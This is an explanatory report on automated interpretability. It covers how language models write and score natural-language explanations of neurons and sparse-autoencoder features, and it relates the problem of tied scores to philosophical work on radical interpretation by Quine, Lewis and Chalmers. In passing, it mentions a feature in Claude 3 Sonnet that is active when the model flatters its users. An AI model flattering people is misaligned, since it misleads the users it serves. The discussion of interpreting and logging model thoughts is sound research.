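# Do automated natural-language explanations of neurons have a determinate meaning to find?

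## How model-written explanations of neurons are made and scored

In automated interpretability, language models write short descriptions of what makes small parts of other language models, such as single neurons, active. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote "the beginning of a new text or document" for one part of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. This description appears in the *oai_token-act-pair* listing on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects such descriptions. Researchers turned to automation because there are so many parts to describe. A language model from 2019 already has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the techniques that now split neural activity into finer parts yield millions.

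Researchers have no set of correct descriptions to compare against, so they usually test how well a description of part of a network predicts that part's activity. A language model receives the description, without access to the network, and predicts how active the part will be on a passage of text. The closer the prediction is to the actual activity, the higher the score. But two descriptions can predict the same activity and still differ in what they attribute to the network. This raises the questions of whether researchers can use the score to choose between them and, if not, whether there is always a fact about which one is right. Philosophers of language have worked on a very similar problem since about 1960. They came to call it radical interpretation, which means working out what someone means or believes with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of their mind. Their arguments challenge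 two assumptions behind the scoring method, that a given part of a network makes sense at all and that it makes sense in human concepts.

### Neurons, activations and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. A neuron is a simple unit within a layer that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to that sum. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation on that token. A typical neuron's activation is close to zero on most tokens. If its large activations all occur on the names of months, an observer will be inclined to call it a month neuron.

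Most neurons do not oblige. Many are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron becomes active on several things with no visible connection. The usual account of this is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that concepts have to share. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the sharing. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rebuilds the activations of a layer from a few active parts out of a large stock. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write the calculation as follows, with $\phi(x)$ for the layer's activations at token position $x$:

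$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x)-b_d)+b_e\big)_i,\qquad \hat\phi(x)=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The weights $W$, the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$ and the directions $d_i$ are all learned in training, which aims to make the rebuilt version $\hat\phi(x)$ close to the original while keeping most of the $f_i(x)$ at zero. Each direction $d_i$ is a *feature*, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation. There are many more features than numbers to rebuild. The autoencoder in *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated explanations go wrong, has 16,384 features for the 3,584 numbers at one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9b. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used autoencoders in which fewer than 60 features had non-zero activations at a time.

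Features tend to be easier to describe than neurons, but the question of rival descriptions is the same for both because each gives one number per input. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) call anything of this kind a *unit*, and this report uses the word for both.

### Explain, simulate, score

Most current work descends from a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much larger GPT-4 in two separate roles, as *explainer* and as *simulator*.

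To explain one neuron, Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL over a large body of text, recorded the neuron's activation on every token, and picked out the excerpts with the highest values, because these had led to better explanations than random excerpts did. According to Zhang and Wang, the explainer then saw five of these excerpts, each 64 tokens long, with negative activations set to zero and the rest rescaled to whole numbers up to 10. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, instead give the selection as the top 20 out of 50,000. The explainer's output was a short phrase, such as the sample in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* that describes a neuron active on references to movies and characters.

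The simulator came next. It received the phrase and some fresh excerpts, but none of the true activations, and predicted a whole number from 0 to 10 for every token. The *simulation score* is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the truth. With $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ for the predicted one, and a bar for an average,

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

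where the sums run over all tokens of all excerpts together, as Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, confirms from OpenAI's released code. A score of 1 means that predicted and true values rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means that the predictions carry no linear information about the truth.

Scores depend on which fresh excerpts are chosen. A neuron that is active on one token in ten thousand will probably be inactive throughout a small random sample, which leaves no actual activity to correlate with the predicted activity. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a *top-and-random* sample of five excerpts in which the neuron is highly active and five random ones. This makes scores steadier with only ten excerpts, but because the neuron is known to be active in half of them, it favours explanations that are too broad.

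The results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data, reports an average of around 0.15. Scores were lower in later layers and for larger subject models, and higher with more capable explainers, though GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those of human contractors. A low correlation score does not show whether the explainer missed the pattern, the simulator misapplied a good description, or there is no short description to find. OpenAI's listed limitations include the possibility that neurons represent "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for".

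### Detection, fuzzing and the pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that simulation took about 74 seconds for five excerpts, compared with about 4 seconds for two simpler tasks it proposed as replacements. Explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 cost \$1,300 with an open model and the simpler tasks, whereas earlier methods would have cost about \$200,000. Paulo and colleagues then published the full system, and a version is now available as open software called delphi.

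In *detection*, a scoring model reads an explanation and a set of whole excerpts and decides whether the unit is active anywhere in each one. EleutherAI's original version used fifty excerpts that activate the feature, five from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and twenty random excerpts that do not. *Fuzzing* works at the level of tokens. Each excerpt has some tokens marked, either those where the feature is active or the wrong ones, and the scoring model decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. A common score for both tasks is balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positive items and accuracy on negative items, so guessing yields 0.5. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores, so the measures are related but not interchangeable.

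Paulo and colleagues justify asking for yes-or-no answers instead of numbers by pointing out that features are sparse. If a feature is inactive on nearly every token, its activation varies mostly in whether it is active, and little in how strongly. Their explainer was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and they gave it 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. They tried different ways of picking the excerpts and found no ideal one. Excerpts with the strongest activations give specific explanations that miss the feature's weaker activity, while excerpts spread evenly over all strengths can give vague ones.

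As of the end of 2026, Neuronpedia runs a variant of the EleutherAI software for its scores and still offers OpenAI's method, with newer models in place of GPT-4. SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses detection with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In *DECODE*, each of the 16,384 Gemma features comes with 20 activating excerpts, three explanations from different explainers and three scores per explanation. Simulation is also still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026), which applies several cooperating models to polysemantic neurons, defines its score as the correlation between predicted and true activations, as Bills and colleagues did. The larger change is that explainers can now revise their first guess. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that forms a hypothesis about a feature, tests it on real activations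 and refines it, in a loop.

### Equal predictions, equal scores

All these procedures score an explanation by the predictions a simulator makes from it, so rival explanations that lead to the same predictions get the same score. This matters more for rival explanations than any difference between the procedures. Suppose a unit reads the six tokens *She drank tea and coffee daily* and its activations are (0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0). One explainer proposes "hot drinks" and another proposes "drinks that contain caffeine". A competent simulator will mark only *tea* and *coffee* under either description, so both explanations lead to the prediction (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0).

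The true activations average 7/3 and the predictions average 1/3. The numerator of the formula is 28/3, about 9.33. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, 202/3 and 4/3, which is about 9.48. The score is 9.33 divided by 9.48, or 0.985. Both explanations get this score because the calculation doesn't include the heat of the drinks or their caffeine.

Let $a$ be the list of true activations, $p(E)$ the list of predictions that the simulator makes from explanation $E$, and $S$ the scoring formula. The score of $E$ is $S(a,p(E))$. If two explanations give the same predictions, so that $p(E_1)=p(E_2)$, then $S(a,p(E_1))=S(a,p(E_2))$ for any $S$, and neither a better formula nor a stricter threshold for a good score can distinguish them. Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 earlier methods for evaluating explanations, in both vision and language and with both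 human and model judges. They wrote each method as a function of two lists: the activations of the unit and the degree to which the explanation applies to each input. The same argument therefore applies to these methods. It also applies to detection and fuzzing, with a list of verdicts in place of predicted activations. In the more compute-intensive ablation scoring, Bills and colleagues put the simulated activations back into the network and compared its outputs. The argument applies there too, because the explanation affects the score only through the simulated activations.

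The scores can still help identify the right explanation. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a unit is active on pets, and the test set holds six pictures: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. "Dog" applies to two pictures, "pet" to three and "animal" to all six. One measure is the overlap between the pictures that activate the unit and the pictures that fit the explanation. It gives "dog" 0.67, "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5, so the correct explanation scores highest. But "domesticated animal" applies to the same three pictures as "pet", so every measure must give the two explanations the same score on these six pictures.

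Different predictions can also receive the same score. Chen proves that multiplying all predictions by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the correlation, so a simulator that outputs (0, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0) in the tea example also scores 0.985. The score therefore doesn't depend on whether an explanation gets the overall strength of the activity right, though it does depend on the proportions. For example, "hot drinks, tea more than coffee" might lead to (0, 0, 4, 0, 3, 0) and a perfect 1. Detection is less sensitive to differences between explanations. "The word *tea*" would score only 0.756 under simulation because it misses *coffee*, but in detection a scoring model would predict that the unit is active somewhere in the sentence, just as it would with "hot drinks".

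An explanation's score depends on the predictions of the simulator, a language model that can make mistakes. Two explanations that are true of exactly the same inputs can therefore receive different scores. For example, "the numerals 2, 3, 5 and 7" and "prime numbers below ten" describe the same numbers, but if the simulator wrongly counts 9 as prime, the second explanation will score lower on any text with a 9 in it. That difference comes from how the simulator interprets the words, so it is not evidence about the unit. Errors can also raise a score. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that an explainer may use a concept it misunderstands and still get a high score if the simulator shares the misunderstanding, and recommends using different models for the two jobs.

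To measure how much wording affects scores, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had a model reword each explanation three times without changing its meaning, then scored all the versions on the same excerpts. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, where 1 would mean that wording has no influence. On the two subject models, the share was 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation, and 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. Simulation scores therefore depend mostly on an explanation's content, while a small gap between two fuzzing scores may be due to phrasing. Even the simulation figures may be somewhat too high, because the same model, Google's Gemini Flash, wrote the paraphrases and scored them.

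### Why rivals tie

Three different situations can produce a pair of equal scores, and they call for different responses. The scores alone don't show which situation produced them.

Rival explanations usually tie because of *undersampling*, meaning that nobody tested the inputs on which they differ. For example, "hot drinks" and "drinks that contain caffeine" make different predictions for text that mentions cola. EleutherAI gives a real pattern of this kind, a feature that is active on the word *stop* after *don't* or *won't*. The explanation "the word *stop*" will do as well as the accurate one on any sample in which *stop* never occurs elsewhere. The 2023 paper credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were too broad. Top-and-random sampling makes such ties more likely. Oikarinen and colleagues took correct explanations, doubled the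 number of inputs each covered by adding random ones, and checked whether the score fell. The correlation fell for 99.9 per cent of units when inputs were sampled evenly, but for only 60 per cent with top-and-random sampling. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) had already raised this complaint against the 2023 scores. The remedy is to find the missing inputs and run them, which is simple in principle but may be laborious.

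More text of the same kind does not always help in choosing between explanations of a neuron. OpenAI's post mentions a neuron that is active on full stops and offers two explanations. The neuron might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences. In conventionally edited English prose, both explanations predict activity at the end of every sentence, so a million more pages would not separate them. This is *coextension*, which means that the explanations apply to exactly the same inputs in some stated set. The set has to be stated because the explanations may differ on a wider one, such as one that includes chat messages, where full stops often have no capital after them. Intervention, which means changing the neuron's activation and observing the effect on the network, can also separate them. If raising the activation makes the next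 word begin with a capital but does not affect how the network handles sentence counts, that is evidence for the first explanation that no record of activations on edited prose could have provided.

There would be *indeterminacy* if no possible test could decide between two explanations. Suppose a unit is active on every mention of a river. "Rivers" explains it, but so does "momentary stages of rivers", which refers to brief slices of a river's history rather than to the lasting thing. No text can mention a river at some moment without also mentioning a stage of it, and if a researcher raises the activation and the model starts to write about rivers, it also writes about their stages. Most people will find the second explanation perverse. That may be a good reason to reject it, but it is a different kind of reason from a failed prediction, and philosophers disagree about whether the perversity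 reveals a fact about what the unit represents or only the interpreter's preference.

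## Quine's rabbit and Lewis's Karl: interpretation from scratch

The choice between "rivers" and "momentary stages of rivers" is adapted from an example by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and seeing whether the local assents or dissents. Quine defines the *stimulus meaning* of the sentence as the situations that would prompt assent together with those that would prompt dissent.

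If the guess is never wrong, then "Gavagai" and "Rabbit", used as one-word sentences, have the same stimulus meaning, and the linguist can safely translate one as the other. But Quine argues that this doesn't show which things the word *gavagai* applies to. It might apply to rabbits, to brief stages of rabbits' lives, or to undetached parts of rabbits. It might name the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or the abstract property of rabbithood. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage and a part of one.

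Quine gives a milder case than the rabbit. An old American five-cent coin had an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other, so "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" were true of the same coins in circulation. A boy who had only just learned about these coins would still react differently to the two phrases if someone showed him a coin with the Indian on the front and some other design on the back. Quine remarks that "with a little felony" one could make such a coin. The rabbit case is unusual because no one could make a rabbit without parts, so this kind of test can't separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part".

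The linguist will still write "rabbit". According to Quine, the linguist is then assuming that the local is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and no short word for their stages or parts. When an explainer describes a neuron in a short English phrase, the description relies on a similar assumption about the neuron.

### Whether grammar can rule out the rivals

The linguist could ask more searching questions, such as "Is this the same gavagai as that?" or "Is there one gavagai here or two?" Quine replies that the linguist must first decide which local expressions mean "same", "one" and "two", and can adjust those decisions to suit any reading of *gavagai*. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman*, one translator renders a question as "Is this the same rabbit as that?", another can render it as "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?", and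 the local's answer fits both translations.

In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) describes Quine as claiming that such readings do not significantly affect which sentences count as true. The philosopher Gareth Evans had challenged this in 1975, arguing that the way words combine provides evidence against the stranger readings. Suppose the linguist has translated *blap* as "white", and a brown rabbit with one white foot hops by. The linguist asks "Blap gavagai?" and the local dissents. The linguist should expect this if *gavagai* applies to rabbits, because the rabbit isn't white. If it applies to rabbit parts, the local should have assented, because the foot is a white rabbit part.

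Someone who defends the translation "rabbit part" can change the translation of *blap*. "Part of something white" doesn't help, because the toes of the white foot are rabbit parts that belong to something white, the foot. "Part of a white animal" gives the right answer here, but the local also calls huts and clouds *blap*, and will say that the foot itself is *blap* although the animal is brown. So *blap* would need a different meaning for different nouns. Quine can accept this because he allows any adjustment that preserves the pattern of assent. Evans wanted a theory that also explains how someone who knows two words can understand the pair on first hearing it, which a list of special cases does not do.

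Evans's argument is much less effective against the rabbit-stage reading. A stage of a brown rabbit is brown, and at any moment there are as many rabbit stages present as rabbits, so questions about the colour and number of the animals in view get the same answers on both readings. The translator has to adjust only questions that span a period of time, such as how many rabbits passed today, and can always do so by replacing "how many rabbits" with "how many series of stages".

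A general recipe also produces rival interpretations that combine as smoothly as the originals. Its main ingredient is what Quine later called a *proxy function*, a rule $f$ that assigns to each object another object, its proxy, so that no two objects share a proxy. The translator then reinterprets every name as naming the proxy of its usual bearer, and every predicate as true of the proxies of the things it is usually true of. For example, a world might contain only a cat called Tom, a mat and a cherry, with Tom on the mat. Tom's proxy could be the cherry, the cherry's proxy the mat, and the mat's proxy Tom.

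| Expression | Usual reading | Reading by proxy |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | the cherry |
| "the cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "the mat" | the mat | Tom |
| "is a cat" | true of Tom | true of the cherry |
| "is on" | true of Tom and the mat, in that order | true of the cherry and Tom, in that order |

"Tom is a cat" now says of the cherry that it is one of the things to which "is a cat" applies, which is true. "Tom is on the mat" is also still true, and "The cherry is on the mat" is still false. "There is exactly one cat" stays true because $f$ never merges two objects into one. In general, if $F$ is the set of things a predicate usually applies to and $F^*$ is the set of their proxies, then

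$$f(x)\in F^*\quad\text{if and only if}\quad x\in F$$

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does everything built from simple sentences with "not", "and", "all" and "same". Evans's test finds nothing wrong, because the adjectives move along with the nouns.

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, turned this into an argument about reference in general. In a 1981 version, he reinterpreted the words of a sentence about cats and mats so that it kept its truth value in every possible situation, actual or not. As the summary in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains, he was attacking *metaphysical realism*, roughly the view that our words are tied to a world independent of our minds. Putnam thought realists could not explain why "cat" refers to cats instead of cherries, but he did not himself conclude that reference is radically indeterminate.

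### Belief and meaning as two unknowns

Whether people assent to a sentence depends on what they believe as well as on what it means, which complicates the linguist's use of assent as a guide to meaning. Suppose a speaker looks out at thick fog and utters a sentence that she has previously used only when it was raining. The sentence may cover fog as well as rain, or she may think it is raining. The interpreter can't tell which from this utterance alone.

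Donald Davidson made this the centre of the problem in papers of 1973 and 1974, and called the problem *radical interpretation*. His interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, one can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it expresses. The interpreter then looks for a theory that derives a truth condition for every sentence of the language from the contributions of its words. To begin, the interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true by the interpreter's own standards. This holds belief roughly fixed, so the interpreter can work out what the sentences mean and then use those meanings to find where the speaker is mistaken.

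This assumption is the principle of *charity*. Quine, who took the name from the philosopher Neil Wilson, had applied a version of it to logic. He argues that beyond a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker, so a translation that has people asserting "p and not p" is probably wrong. Davidson extended the principle to beliefs in general and thought no one could interpret a speaker without it.

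Davidson accepted that several theories might fit a speaker equally well, but this did not trouble him. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. The comparison works well for "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" if the rest of the theory compensates. But it would not help someone who wants to know whether a neuron is active on hot drinks or on caffeine, because those descriptions disagree about cola.

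### Karl

David Lewis, another American philosopher, allowed more evidence than Quine did. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks us to imagine that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of all his particles, his whole history, and what he would do if things were different. The problem is to get from these facts to his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out in practice. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe or mean, so anything the physical facts leave open is indeterminate.

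Lewis proposes six constraints on a solution, which he takes from common sense about people:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in our opinion, with allowance for mistakes that his evidence and upbringing would make understandable.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to utter a sentence only when it is true, and expect this of one another.
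- Generativity: a finite and reasonably simple set of rules yields the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Davidson's method relies mainly on Charity, Generativity and the Triangle principle. Lewis objects that it attends too much to what people say and too little to the rest of their behaviour. He prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all of Karl's evidence and behaviour, treating speech as one kind of behaviour among others, and then to assign meanings to Karl's sentences.

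Lewis also distinguishes three ways a solution might fail to be unique. The meanings of whole sentences may leave the meanings of their parts open, which is Quine's point about *gavagai*, and Lewis thinks it hopeless to deny this without some further constraint. There may also be no perfect solution, only various compromises, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to accept that two solutions could fit all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes, desires or says. If someone proved that this could happen, he writes, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

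Lewis himself labels that a declaration of faith ("Credo"). No example could refute it, since he would respond to any example by looking for another constraint. Still, he can reasonably ask his opponents to produce a convincing pair of rival interpretations of a whole person, and in 1974 he had not seen one.

Nine years later, Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) corrected the focus on a single individual. A certain state of a Texas Instruments 58C calculator is that of having a particular number in register 17. A defective 58C can be in the same state even if the state no longer has its usual causes and effects there. We still say the number is in the register, because that is the best interpretation of 58Cs in general. Lewis thinks Karl's states likewise get their content from the best interpretation of Karl's kind. If several interpretations tie for best, Karl's attitudes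 are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict, and Lewis suggests we might credit Karl only with what they all agree on. If "hot drinks" and "drinks that contain caffeine" tied as explanations of a neuron, an explainer could likewise report only "tea and coffee, at least".

### Naturalness

Lewis supplied the further constraint on the meanings of words in his answer to Putnam. He had argued in 1983 that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. Mass and charge are perfectly natural. Being a cat is less natural, but far more so than being a proxy of a cat under some arbitrary rule. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) he applied this to reference, arguing that a word refers to whatever best combines naturalness with fit to the way people use the word. Cats and their proxies fit the use of "cat" equally well, so the word refers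 to cats because being a cat is the more natural property.

Putnam objects that if the realist adds "words refer to natural things" to the theory, that is just another sentence, and a proxy function can reinterpret "refer" and "natural" along with everything else. Lewis replies that reference to natural things is a condition the interpretation has to meet, whether or not anyone states it, rather than another sentence for the interpretation to make true. His reply seems logically right. But it assumes that some things are objectively more similar than others, however we describe them, so it won't persuade a philosopher who doubts that.

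Another worry is that it seems arbitrary for what Karl means to depend on which properties are natural, when nothing in his head refers to naturalness. In *Reply to Critics*, J. R. G. Williams (2021) tries to derive the preference for natural properties from something less mysterious. He considers a "twisted" interpretation of a person called Sally, in which each of her concepts stands for something bizarre but the oddities cancel out, so her thoughts keep their truth conditions. Sally forms beliefs by looking for good explanations of what she sees. Bizarre properties do not explain anything, so the twisted interpretation represents her as reasoning badly. If the correct interpretation is the one on which she responds best to reasons, the twisted one is wrong, and naturalness matters because of its link to explanation.

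Imogen Dickie, one of the critics, replied with an example. Sally sees red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do so, but a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet on a whim. Redness explains nothing in that world, so it has no advantage over a twisted alternative, yet Sally still seems able to think about red balls. Williams answers that her conclusion is false but justified, because it would have been a good explanation of her evidence. To defend this, he has to say that the demon's world is not normal, even for people who have always lived there, and that a method of forming beliefs only needs to work in normal worlds. His answer is consistent, but it makes what Sally is thinking about depend on a contestable definition of "normal".

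Williams's argument doesn't directly apply to a single neuron, because it concerns an agent who weighs evidence and draws conclusions, and a neuron does neither. A preference for natural descriptions of the neuron therefore needs another justification, perhaps the part the neuron plays in a larger system that does draw conclusions. It is also unclear which properties are natural for a language model, whose inputs are tokens rather than objects like rabbits and rivers.

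### The neuron as a native speaker

Much of the linguist's situation carries over to automated interpretability.

| Radical translation | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|
| a speaker of an unknown language | one unit in a network |
| situations in which the linguist asks "Gavagai?" | excerpts in the test set |
| assent | high activation |
| stimulus meaning | the unit's activations on all possible inputs |
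| a proposed translation | an explanation |
| the linguist's forecast of the next answer | the simulator's predictions |

Quine thinks that the linguist can translate "Gavagai" as a sentence, "a rabbit is there", and that only its translation as a word is uncertain. A unit's activation is more like the sentence. If the explanation "rivers" claims only that the unit is active where the text mentions a river, then "stages of rivers" makes the same claim, and the tie between them doesn't matter to anyone using the explanation to predict the network's behaviour. It matters only to someone who also claims that the unit refers to rivers, which simulation scores don't test.

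The comparison is less exact for dissent. Quine's local can say no, which is different from saying nothing, and the linguist uses this difference to identify logical words. A word for "not" turns sentences that get assent into sentences that get dissent. An activation of zero could correspond to either "no" or silence, and we can't tell which from the activation alone.

In other respects, the interpreter of a network is much better off than the linguist. Researchers can rerun a passage with one word changed, write passages that nobody would publish, and intervene on the unit itself. This gives them most of what Lewis granted to his interpreter of Karl. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Lewis did not think of this as a real-life task, but that it has become more like one with AI systems, since we can have almost complete knowledge of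 the algorithm.

But a single unit has no sentences in which its "word" combines with others, so Evans's test cannot be applied, and no one can ask the unit whether this is the same river as that. Most of Lewis's constraints don't apply either. A unit has no actions to rationalize, and it has no language, which the constraints on truthfulness, on rules for sentences and on what Karl would say all require. Only something like charity remains, as a presumption that the unit does something sensible. Even the calculator example is of limited help, because it is hard to say what kind a neuron belongs to. Every 58C has the same design, but two networks trained from different random starting points do not generally have matching neurons in matching places.

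These gaps concern a unit taken alone. A whole language model produces sentences, draws inferences and answers questions, so it is a far better stand-in for Karl than any of its neurons. Some research even looks for combination inside a network. Chalmers describes 2024 work by Feng and colleagues, who trained small classifiers, known as probes, to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to find which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". If units combined like this, a researcher could ask whether a proposed meaning for one of them still works when it is combined with the others, much as Evans asked about white rabbits.

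### Chalmers's log of a system's thoughts

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks interpreters should aim for whole thoughts anyway. He wants to recover *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing that something is so, or desiring or intending that it be so. He points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition is not enough, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

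Chalmers presents his proposal, *computational interpretation*, as a third version of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour and Lewis's from physical facts. Chalmers's interpreter tries to work out a system's attitudes from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. The long-term goal is *thought logging*, in which a second system keeps a running list of the first system's attitudes. In his example, a log for a chess program records the goal of winning, then an 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log would often be infinite, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, so he suggests recording only active or important attitudes. Some attitudes may need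 new notation because our language cannot express them.

To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows the attitudes to be "generalized" ones, which even a thermostat has when it aims at 70 degrees. He is cautious about what sparse autoencoders contribute to such a log. One feature of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic. This feature need not be the model's concept of sycophancy, because a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery, just as a person can. "The model is flattering someone" and "the model is representing flattery" are rival explanations of the same feature. Examples of a model flattering its users won't distinguish between them, but a passage in which the model bluntly describes a flatterer might.

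Another of his concerns leads to rival interpretations that no experiment on the network could decide between. Putnam argued in 1975 that what our word "water" refers to depends on our surroundings. On a planet where the lakes held a different liquid that looked and tasted the same, people just like us would use "water" for that liquid. If this is right, two identical networks in different surroundings could have units that represent different things, even if every activation and the result of every intervention were the same. Chalmers suggests either including the surroundings in the evidence or settling for a description such as "the clear liquid around here". What each unit represents would still be determinate, but it would depend partly on facts outside the network.

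The abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, argues that indeterminacy threatens the whole proposal. If attitudes are whatever makes best sense of a system, as Davidson held, several incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of it. There would then be no single list of thoughts to recover, and the log would reflect the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up Davidson's view of attitudes or defend constraints strict enough to single out one set.

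It gives no example of two such sets, but the chess program provides one. We can interpret the program as wanting to win and believing that moving the queen to f8 will win. The move makes equally good sense if we interpret the program as wanting to lose and believing that the same move will lose. If we reverse its goal and all its beliefs about which moves win, the two interpretations predict the same move in every position. Unlike the difference between rabbits and rabbit stages, this difference would matter to anyone responsible for the program.

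The program's moves are compatible with both logs, but charity favours rejecting the reversed one, because it would make the program wrong about almost every position it evaluated. The internal facts that Chalmers adds also count against the reversed log, if the state that we might label "this move wins" is regularly active for moves that do win, and if such a correlation helps determine what a state represents. Chalmers thinks that it does, along with what the system uses the state for, though he adds that theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies". Constraints that philosophers already defend are therefore enough to reject the reversed log in this case. But someone who accepted the record of the program's play and rejected both charity and the link between correlation and content would have no reason to prefer either log.

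## A neuron for the year 2000: rivals that differ only on rare inputs

Unlike the two interpretations of the chess program, which agree about every move it will ever make, most rival explanations of neurons disagree about some input. Running the network on that input would settle the disagreement in a fraction of a second, but nobody has come across it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily this happens with an invented neuron that is active only on "2000". The explainer writes "the years 2000 and 2001". "The year 2000" would be exactly right, but the two explanations differ only on text that mentions 2001.

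### The odds of meeting "2001"

In OpenAI's top-and-random sample of ten excerpts, the top five all contain "2000", which both explanations cover, so the mistake shows only if "2001" turns up in the random five. Let $p$ be the share of excerpts in the corpus that contain "2001". A random excerpt lacks it with probability $1-p$, and all five lack it with probability $(1-p)^5$, so the chance of catching the mistake is

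$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, about 0.5 per cent of tests will distinguish the two explanations. In the rest, both get a perfect score. This estimate leaves out the chance that one of the top excerpts also mentions 2001. Years tend to appear together, so the real chance of distinguishing this pair may be a good deal higher. The estimate is safer when the explanations differ over something that doesn't tend to appear near what the neuron responds to.

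To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one telling excerpt, a researcher needs $n$ random excerpts with $(1-p)^n\le 0.05$, which gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For $p$ = 0.1 per cent that means about 3,000 excerpts, and for one in 100,000 it means 300,000. Running the network on so much text is cheap, but the simulator has to read it too. At the speeds that EleutherAI measured in 2024, simulating 3,000 excerpts would take about twelve hours and detection about 43 minutes, for one explanation of one unit. The same formula also limits what a clean record can prove. If an explanation makes no mistakes on 3,000 random excerpts, its error rate is probably below one in a thousand, but a rival that differs from it on one excerpt in a million is still in the running.

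Even a mistake that does show up may lower the score only slightly. Suppose one random excerpt mentions 2001 once, so that of the 640 tokens in ten 64-token excerpts, five activate the neuron (all equally strongly) and six fit the explanation. The correlation drops from 1 to 0.91, still above the 0.8 that OpenAI treated as the mark of a good explanation. Over the whole corpus, if the two years are equally common, the correlation would be about 0.71.

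### The audit of 2023

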